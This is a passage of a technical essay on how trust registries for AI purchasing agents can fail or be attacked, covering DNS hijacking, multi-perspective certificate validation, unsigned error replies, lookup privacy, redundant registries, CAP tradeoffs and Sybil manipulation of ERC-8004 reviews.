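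The Sea Turtle attackers intercepted traffic without diverting any routes. Cisco's Talos research group reported in 2019 that they had compromised about 40 organisations in 13 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. They broke into companies that manage domain names, pointed the victims' DNS records to their own servers, and collected the passwords people entered there. They also obtained certificates for the victims' domain names. The operator of a trust registry can reduce this risk by choosing a domain company that makes a person confirm each change through a separate channel, although this also delays urgent changes.

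A false certificate is less useful against agents that already hold the registry's public signing key. The attacker can set up an encrypted connection and read the lookups, but cannot sign a new rating. If the agents also check dates and version numbers, the attacker can do little except block their lookups. Agents that rely on TLS alone would accept any rating from the false server.

### Checking a domain from several places

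Before issuing a certificate, an issuer typically asks the applicant to put a random code on the website or in its DNS records, then looks for the code. If an attacker has diverted traffic between the issuer and the website, the issuer finds the code on the attacker's machine and concludes that the attacker controls the domain. According to Princeton CITP, the first public warning about this came in 2015, and the first real demonstration came in 2017, when researchers obtained a false certificate in a controlled test.

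The remedy is to look for the code from several distant places as well. A diverted route often attracts traffic from only part of the internet, so some of the places will reach the real website and find no code. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) made such checks compulsory, with 22 certificate issuers in favour and none against. It cites real thefts in which attackers had obtained certificates through diverted routes. The current text, CA/Browser Forum (2026), phases the rule in like this:

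| From | Remote places required | If too many disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The issuer may still issue the certificate |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | The issuer must refuse |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The issuer must refuse |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | The issuer must refuse |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | The issuer must refuse |

These places are in addition to the issuer's main location, and any two must be at least 500 km apart. One may get a different result if there are two to five places, and two may if there are six or more. Since March 2026, the places whose results agree must also lie in at least two of the five regions used to allocate internet addresses. The places may not share a DNS cache, because one false entry could make all their results wrong.

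The best measurements of how well this works come from Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*. They diverted routes on the real internet nearly 1,500 times, using only their own addresses. In each test, one machine played the victim and another the attacker, and the researchers recorded which of the two received the checks from 106 data centres. For each victim, they calculated the share of attackers that would have failed to get a certificate, then took the median over all victims.

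At most 53 per cent of attackers failed when the check came from one place, compared with at least 92 per cent when it came from the best choice of one main location and five remote ones. Against the set-ups already in use, the median share of attackers that failed was 82 per cent for Let's Encrypt and 97 per cent for Cloudflare.

The study also found that spreading the checking places as widely as possible isn't always best. If the issuer tolerates one disagreement and has only one checking place in South America, an attacker can ignore South America. Two places there would force the attacker to deceive at least one of them. The strongest arrangements with six remote places and two permitted disagreements usually put three places in each of two regions.

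These percentages apply only to attacks in which the attacker announces a block of addresses the same size as the victim's. If the attacker announces a smaller block, as in 2018, Birge-Lee and colleagues expect the false route to reach every place the issuer checks from, so the checks would miss the attack. The 2018 routes did not spread everywhere, so checks from several places might have caught them, but an issuer can't rely on that. RPKI routing records that rule out smaller blocks help against this kind of attack. All the test machines belonged to one hosting company, so attackers elsewhere may do better or worse than the percentages suggest.

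Checks from more places would not have stopped Sea Turtle either, since every place would have found the same altered domain record. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation*, regard checking from more places as only a "heuristic" improvement because an attacker close to the website's own server can intercept all the checks. They propose that domain owners publish a signed policy in DNS that requires issuers to verify control through cryptographic keys. This would protect against any attacker on the network, but not against one who takes over the owner's DNS account.

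The proposal depends on DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records. Cimaszewski and colleagues report that only a small fraction of domains use it, mainly because owners worry about outages and find it hard to replace keys. Nearly 85 per cent of users rely on their internet provider's DNS servers, some of which don't check the signatures. But the CA/Browser Forum's rules now require every certificate issuer to check them. A trust registry that signs its domain records therefore makes it harder to obtain a false certificate in its name, even if few clients check the signatures themselves.

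Agent registries also have to protect their own admission checks. If the Agent Name Service tests control of a domain from only one place, an attacker who hijacks a network route for a few minutes could register an impostor under a real supplier's name. The registry would then hold a false record and send it, with a valid signature, to clients on every network.

### An unsigned "try later"

A registry may sign every rating and still leave its error messages unsigned. Marlinspike (2009), in *Defeating OCSP With The Character '3'*, found this weakness in OCSP replies. Each reply began with a status code, such as "successful" or "try later", that the signature did not cover. A successful reply had to include signed data, but an error did not, so an attacker who intercepted the connection could answer any check with "try later", a message one character long. Most programs that Marlinspike tested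 then accepted the certificate without a warning.

Mozilla's developers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*, the public record of Marlinspike's report to Mozilla, one called it bizarre that the signature did not cover the most basic part of the reply. Another pointed out that an attacker who could send "try later" could just as well block the reply, and thought the real fault was that browsers failed open. Mozilla eventually closed the report as invalid.

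The second developer was right about browsers that treated an error and silence alike. Signing the "try later" message would not have protected them, because the attacker could have blocked the answer instead. But many clients treat errors and silence differently, and forging an unsigned error can then do more harm than blocking the answer. For example, the purchasing company might let its agents ask unknown suppliers for prices but refuse all contact with suppliers rated below 70. A forged "no such supplier" would make a supplier rated 20 look unknown, so the agents could ask it for prices. A forged "too many requests, wait 24 hours" could stop an agent from asking the registry again for a day, even if the attacker controlled its connection for only a second.

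Error messages therefore need authentication too. A registry can sign "no such supplier" together with the name and the date, much as DNSSEC provides signed proof that a domain name does not exist. It can't always sign messages about its own failures, since the signing system may have failed. The agents should treat an unsigned error as if they had received no response, and should never let it delay a retry beyond a fixed limit, such as one minute. In a real overload, this limit would make them retry sooner than the registry specified, so they should still lengthen the wait after each failed attempt until it reaches the limit.

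The current rules for certificate issuers similarly distinguish between domains that use DNSSEC and domains that don't. Before issuing a certificate, an issuer looks up a DNS record in which the domain's owner can name the permitted issuers. If the lookup fails, the issuer may go ahead only if it has retried at least once, the fault lies outside its own systems, and it has confirmed that the domain does not use DNSSEC. That confirmation comes from signed records higher up in DNS, so an attacker cannot make a protected domain look unprotected by blocking replies.

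Strict error handling can also block legitimate sites. By 2021 Firefox displayed an error page when a certificate service replied "try later". *tryLater OCSP response causes hard failure when stapled*, a report by a user called mt, describes a website that had attached such a reply to its certificate by mistake. Firefox blocked the site, while Chrome connected as usual. Although no attacker was involved, Firefox users had to wait until someone corrected the fault.

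### What lookups reveal about an organisation's agents

An attacker who only reads a company's lookups causes no errors but learns about its business. A lookup for a supplier the company has never used suggests a new project, and a burst of lookups before a payment run suggests when it will pay suppliers. A fraudster can then impersonate a supplier that the company's agents already trust and send a false invoice on the day they expect a real one.

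Even the number of agents is easy to estimate. Suppose an observer of unencrypted lookups counts 167 a second for 50 different suppliers and knows that each record lasts 300 seconds. The company then has about

167 × 300 ÷ 50 ≈ 1,000 agents.

TLS hides the suppliers' names from the network, but an observer can still see when the company contacts the registry and how much data they exchange. The registry's operator can see every lookup, the same privacy problem that led Let's Encrypt to close its OCSP service. If the operator also sells market research, or a thief copies the registry's logs, the company's list of suppliers may reach its competitors.

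The registry doesn't learn which suppliers the company is asking about if suppliers attach statements to their own messages, or if the company downloads a table of all ratings. A shared cache hides how many agents the company has and which of them asked, but not which suppliers they asked about. The company could also request records in groups. If the registry divides its 20,000 suppliers into 200 groups, an agent can download all 100 records in Northgate's group, and the registry learns only that the agent wanted one of them. Each lookup then returns 100 records instead of one.

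Another method sends encrypted lookups through a relay run by an independent organisation. The relay's operator can see which company sent a lookup but not what it contains, while the registry's operator can see only the contents. The two would have to combine their logs to match companies with suppliers. However, the relay is one more service that can fail, and the registry can no longer give each company its own quota, the same problem DNSWL had with shared DNS servers.

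## Whether several registries or a decentralised one would fail less

If one registry's failure can stop a company's buying, using several registries run by different operators may seem safer. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five ways of listing AI agents and conclude that centralised ones create single points of failure and tie users to one seller. Some of these researchers also build two of the decentralised systems compared, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA Index, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

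The argument for using several registries is that a single registry is a single point of failure, while several would fail independently and clients could combine their answers. By this argument, a client would be safer using several registries than one.

The premise about a single point of failure is true but easy to overstate, because clients with recent copies can keep working through an outage at their only registry. A false record still reaches all of them, though. The other premises depend on what "decentralised" means. It could mean that several companies each form their own ratings, that several organisations store copies of the same ratings, or that anyone can add reviews to a shared public record. Storing extra copies protects against a broken machine, but a wrong rating is copied along with the rest.

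### Three registries and how to count their votes

Suppose the purchasing company uses three registries that form their own ratings, are each up 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently. If an agent needs approval from all three before it buys, the chance that all three can answer is

0.999³ ≈ 0.997,

or 99.7 per cent, which is worse than using one registry. If two approvals are enough, the chance that at least two can answer is

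0.999³ + 3 × 0.999² × 0.001 ≈ 0.999997,

or 99.9997 per cent. If one approval is enough, the agent lacks an answer only when all three are down, about a thirtieth of a second a year.

False ratings change the comparison. Suppose each registry also has a 1 per cent chance of holding a false high rating for a particular bad supplier, again independently of the others.

| Rule | Downtime in a 30-day month | Chance that the agents accept the bad supplier | Wrong registries needed to shut out a good supplier |
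|---|---|---|---|
| One registry only | 43 minutes | 1 per cent | 1 |
| Three registries, all must approve | 2 hours 10 minutes | 0.0001 per cent | 1 |
| Three registries, two must approve | 8 seconds | 0.03 per cent | 2 |
| Three registries, one must approve | Almost none | 3 per cent | 3 |

Accepting approval from any one of the three registries nearly eliminates downtime but triples the risk from false ratings, because an intruder can choose the weakest. In every column, requiring two approvals is better than using one registry. This is the best case for decentralisation, and it requires three times as many lookups, about 500 a second instead of 167.

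The number of approvals an agent requires also determines how fast a revocation takes effect. Suppose Northgate Paper stops delivering, and the three registries lower its rating after 10 minutes, 1 hour and 6 hours. If no ratings are cached, agents that need all three approvals stop buying after 10 minutes, those that need two stop after an hour, and those that need only one stop after 6 hours.

Clients can combine answers only if they know what each answer means. One registry may rate punctual delivery out of 100 while another rates customer satisfaction out of 5. The company can set a separate threshold for each registry and count the approvals. If the registries rate the same thing on the same scale, it can take the median instead, because a single false rating changes the median much less than the average. For ratings of 55, 60 and a false 100, the average is about 72, which passes a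 threshold of 70, but the median is 60, which fails. The program that combines the answers must also be reliable, because if it runs only in the company's shared cache, one fault there can make every agent accept everyone.

### Shared clouds, data and software

The figure of 8 seconds holds only if the registries fail independently. If a tenth of each registry's downtime comes from a cloud provider that all three use, all three are down together 0.01 per cent of the time. The agents then cannot get two answers for about 4.4 minutes a month, more than 30 times as long. If all the downtime comes from the shared provider, the figure is 43 minutes, the same as with a single registry.

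A shared data source does the same to correctness. If all three registries base their ratings on one auditor's reports, a single false report can produce three false approvals, which no voting rule would catch. The agreement could make matters worse if the company's staff take it as confirmation. If the registries run the same program and copy one another's entries, one malformed record could also crash them all, as happened to Google's copies of Service Control in June 2025.

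AGNTCY's directory has such dependencies even though its design is distributed. Different organisations can run their own parts of it, but Muscariello and colleagues expect them to keep the records in storage from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Publishers who sign their records use Sigstore, which issues short-lived signing certificates and logs their use. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Sigstore is a "partially centralized trust root" and suggest also recording fingerprints of the signatures on a blockchain through the ERC-8004 standard.

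The NANDA Index, which points clients to descriptions of agents kept elsewhere, is due to run at 15 universities. That would protect it from a power cut on one campus, but not from a fault in a program that all 15 run.

Agent registries are too new to show how much of their downtime overlaps. A company that wants independent registries has to ask each operator which cloud, signing service and sources of evidence it uses, and ask again when those change.

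### Why a replicated registry must choose during a network split

Storing the same ratings at several sites creates a further problem when the sites cannot communicate. Suppose one registry has sites in Frankfurt and Dublin, and the link between them breaks while both keep running. Engineers call this a partition. Staff in Frankfurt lower a supplier's rating from 82 to 35. An agent that can reach only Dublin then asks for the rating.

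Dublin's software cannot detect whether the rating is unchanged or an update has failed to arrive. It can send the 82, which is out of date, or send nothing until the link is back, but it cannot guarantee both an answer and the latest rating while the link is down.

This is the CAP theorem, named after consistency (every answer reflects the latest update), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when links break). According to *CAP theorem*, the computer scientist Eric Brewer presented it as a conjecture in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002. Brewer later said that designers have to give up consistency or availability only while a partition lasts, which makes the common summary "two out of three" misleading. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) treats the theorem as one case of a wider conflict in unreliable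 systems between never doing anything wrong and eventually doing something.

The purchasing company can estimate how many errors each choice would cause. Suppose the link breaks for 43 minutes, when all 50 suppliers have a rating of 82, and half of the 1,000 agents can reach only Dublin. Frankfurt lowers one supplier's rating at the start of the break. If Dublin keeps answering, its 500 agents make 258,000 false acceptances. If Dublin stops answering and the agents fail closed, they make about 15,000 false acceptances before their cached copies expire, but also about 11.9 million false refusals. As in an ordinary outage, the better choice depends on whether the agents are asking for prices or making payments.

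A third site reduces the damage. If every update needs confirmation from two of the three sites and one site is cut off, the other two can keep accepting updates and answering queries. Only the isolated site must either refuse queries or risk giving stale answers, so fewer clients are affected.

Separate registries with their own ratings have no shared record to keep consistent, and each can keep answering queries. But an agent that can reach only one of them has to decide whether one approval is enough. Under the voting rule, the company therefore faces much the same choice between refusing and relying on weaker evidence.

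### Where distributed designs still depend on a centre

AGNTCY's directory comes closest to avoiding the tradeoff between availability and false acceptance, at least for delivering records. Muscariello and colleagues rely on storage companies to keep records available but not to keep them unaltered. Clients can fetch a record from any company that holds a copy, because they can check it against the fingerprint in its address. One working copy out of three is enough, and a corrupted copy fails the check, so it can't cause a false acceptance.

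The fingerprint does not show that a record is the latest or that its contents are true. Clients find records through an index, which they locate using a lookup table spread across many participants' machines. A publisher removes an agent from an index by issuing a new index without it, but the old one still has a valid fingerprint, and clients do not have to check that an index is no older than the last one they saw. An attacker can also announce false indexes. The design makes this harder by requiring whoever announces an index to host it, but does not yet limit the number of announcements.

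*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer design that keeps a central component but reduces its role. A Root keeps the list of approved registries, the registries enrol agents, and resolvers copy the registries' data and answer clients. The Root holds no records of individual agents, so most lookups do not involve it. If the Root stops working, resolvers can keep answering from their copies, but they will not learn if the Root's operator has expelled a registry. An intruder who controls the Root could approve a fraudulent registry for every resolver.

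Zhang and colleagues built a prototype with each part on its own server. A lookup took 25 milliseconds on average, though the slowest 1 per cent took 165 milliseconds or more. The prototype handled over 29,000 lookups a second, enough for about 170 companies like the one in the example. These results show that the design is fast, but the team reports no test in which the Root failed or a link broke, so they don't show whether it fails less. The design also doesn't assess how agents behave, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a correctly registered agent may still misuse its tools.

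The Agent Name Service (ANS) has central dependencies of its own, because it ties agents to domain names and to certificates from issuers that clients already trust. Even if ANS were federated, with many companies running registries, clients would still rely on the domain name system and a small number of certificate issuers.

### ERC-8004: permanent records of doubtful reviews

A blockchain goes further and removes the operator. Many computers keep the same public record, and none of them can quietly change or delete an entry on its own. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and reviewing AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent there, or review one they do not own or operate, by paying a transaction fee.

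Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this produces ratings a client could use in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* They collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from each launch until 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and 155,300 reviews. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that declared a service.

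They set four conditions for a trustworthy score, and the registry met none of them. Reviews must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the score at will, each review must reflect a real dealing, and cheaters must lose more than they gain.

Reviewers can enter almost any number and label it as they like. Some entered revenue of up to nearly $5,000. Others used the label "review" for marks out of both 5 and 100. The standard allows this so that developers can record many kinds of information, but an average of such numbers has no clear meaning.

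The average is also easy to move. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, a single further review with the value

(n + 1) × t − n × m

changes the average to any target t. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to 0. Limiting reviews to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but an attacker could still add several reviews of 100. To lift an agent from m to t, the number needed is

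n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t),

rounded up. For an agent with four reviews averaging 80, four more would raise the score to 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

At least 98.7 per cent of reviews on each blockchain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The reviewers might have dealt with the agents without recording it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched payment records on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent the type of payment that agents normally receive. Some of the rest may have used a free service or paid another way, but a client probably could not tell them from people who had never used the agent.

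Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account and grouping accounts whose funding led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
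| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove fraud, and the flagged share may be too high, because a business that pays many unrelated customers from one account could produce the same pattern. The reviewers' behaviour still supports the suspicion, since their reviews look automated, whatever the motive. Members of the largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base had reviewed a single agent 1,181 times.

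On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Few criminals would bother for that amount, but manipulating the score of an agent that handled $50,000 in payments would cost the same.

ERC-8004 warns against averaging all reviews and expects each client to choose which reviewers to count. That would exclude many of the fake reviews, but the client would need to know which reviewers to trust, and that is the kind of question it wanted the registry to answer. Services that rate reviewers do not yet exist, according to Xiong and colleagues. The service Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base, but a client that relies on it is again depending on a central registry.

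The study also shows that three copies of a design may add little. The same software, with the same weaknesses, runs on all three blockchains, and an agent's scores on different blockchains showed no significant correlation. A client that combined the scores would have little reason to trust the result. The blockchains themselves did not fail, since they preserved the reviews as written, including the worthless ones. A centralised registry that let anyone post reviews for a fraction of a cent would have the same problem, although its staff could delete the fake reviews.

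### Which formulas can resist fake reviewers

In a Sybil attack, one person pretends to be many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources. That leaves open whether a better formula could make the fake identities useless.

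Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula can resist fake accounts. A symmetric formula uses only the pattern of reviews, so swapping two participants' names would swap their scores. A fraudster can defeat it by creating a fake account for every real one and repeating every real review among the fakes. The fake Northgate then has the same place in the copy as the real one has in the original, so it receives the same score of 82. Plain averages and counts of satisfied customers are symmetric, so more reviews would not fix them.

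Some asymmetric formulas, which start from participants the client already trusts, do pass Cheng and Friedman's test. One of them, maximum flow, treats each past payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. Suppose the purchasing company has paid a partner $100, and that partner has paid a new supplier $30. At most $30 could flow from the company through the partner to the supplier, so the supplier's score is 30. If the supplier invents a thousand customers who each pay it a million dollars, its score stays at 30, because no pipe leads from the company to the invented customers.

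But the supplier can still profit by creating many fake identities, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Each one can score as high as its creator, though no higher. If the supplier sets up 100 fake suppliers and sends each a recorded payment of $30, each also scores 30. A company that gave every supplier credit up to its score would then lend the fraudster over $3,000 instead of $30.

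*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests related formulas on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, over 157 days. The formulas rate an unfamiliar seller by counting only payments from buyers who also pay a seller the client already uses. A fraudster's fake buyers must therefore spend real money with honest sellers, and cannot get it back. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the best-performing formula cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, against 0.9 per cent for a simple count of shared customers. That formula also correctly predicted the next seller for 23.6 per cent of buyers with its top-ranked choice, compared with 3.7 per cent when sellers were ranked by total number of customers.

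This is a large improvement on ERC-8004's average, but it measures which sellers people choose, not whether those sellers deliver. The protection also depends on how much a client has spent. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, and 20 per cent of that is about $7.50, which would not deter someone hoping to steal $50,000. A new client has no familiar sellers to start from, and for other clients the guarantee depends on the fraudster controlling none of their familiar sellers.

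Defences of this kind also disadvantage honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes Friedman and Resnick's analysis of places where new names are free. Everyone there has to distrust newcomers, since a cheat can always return as one. Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one free name that cannot be replaced, which again requires some way to tell people apart.

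### What a central operator can do

A central operator can check company documents, limit each applicant to one identity and delete fraudulent entries. On ERC-8004, reviewers can mark their own reviews as withdrawn, but nobody can delete reviews, even fake ones. A central operator can also revoke trust with one change, which reaches every purchasing agent within five minutes if the agents look up ratings directly. With three registries, three sets of staff have to learn of the problem.

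A federation can keep part of this advantage. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) argues that if each registry has a clear owner, others can ban one organisation's registry without agreement from the whole network. The ban is quick, but it also cuts off every honest agent listed there.

One operator is also easier to hold responsible. If Northgate's rating falls to 20 by mistake, its managers know whom to contact, and they can sue if the operator ignores them. But a known operator can still be secretive, as DigiNotar was about its false certificates. DigiNotar lost its authority because browser makers, which were separate companies, could each stop trusting it. Independent organisations can therefore help check a central registry even if they publish no ratings, for example by comparing copies of its transparency log.

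The purchasing company could use different voting rules for different actions. Its agents could ask a supplier for prices if any one registry approves, but require two approvals for a large payment. If any registry revokes its trust in a supplier, the agents could hold payments to that supplier until an employee investigates. In the earlier example, this would stop payments to Northgate after 10 minutes instead of an hour. One corrupted registry could then delay payments to honest suppliers, but it could not approve a large payment alone or cut those suppliers off permanently.
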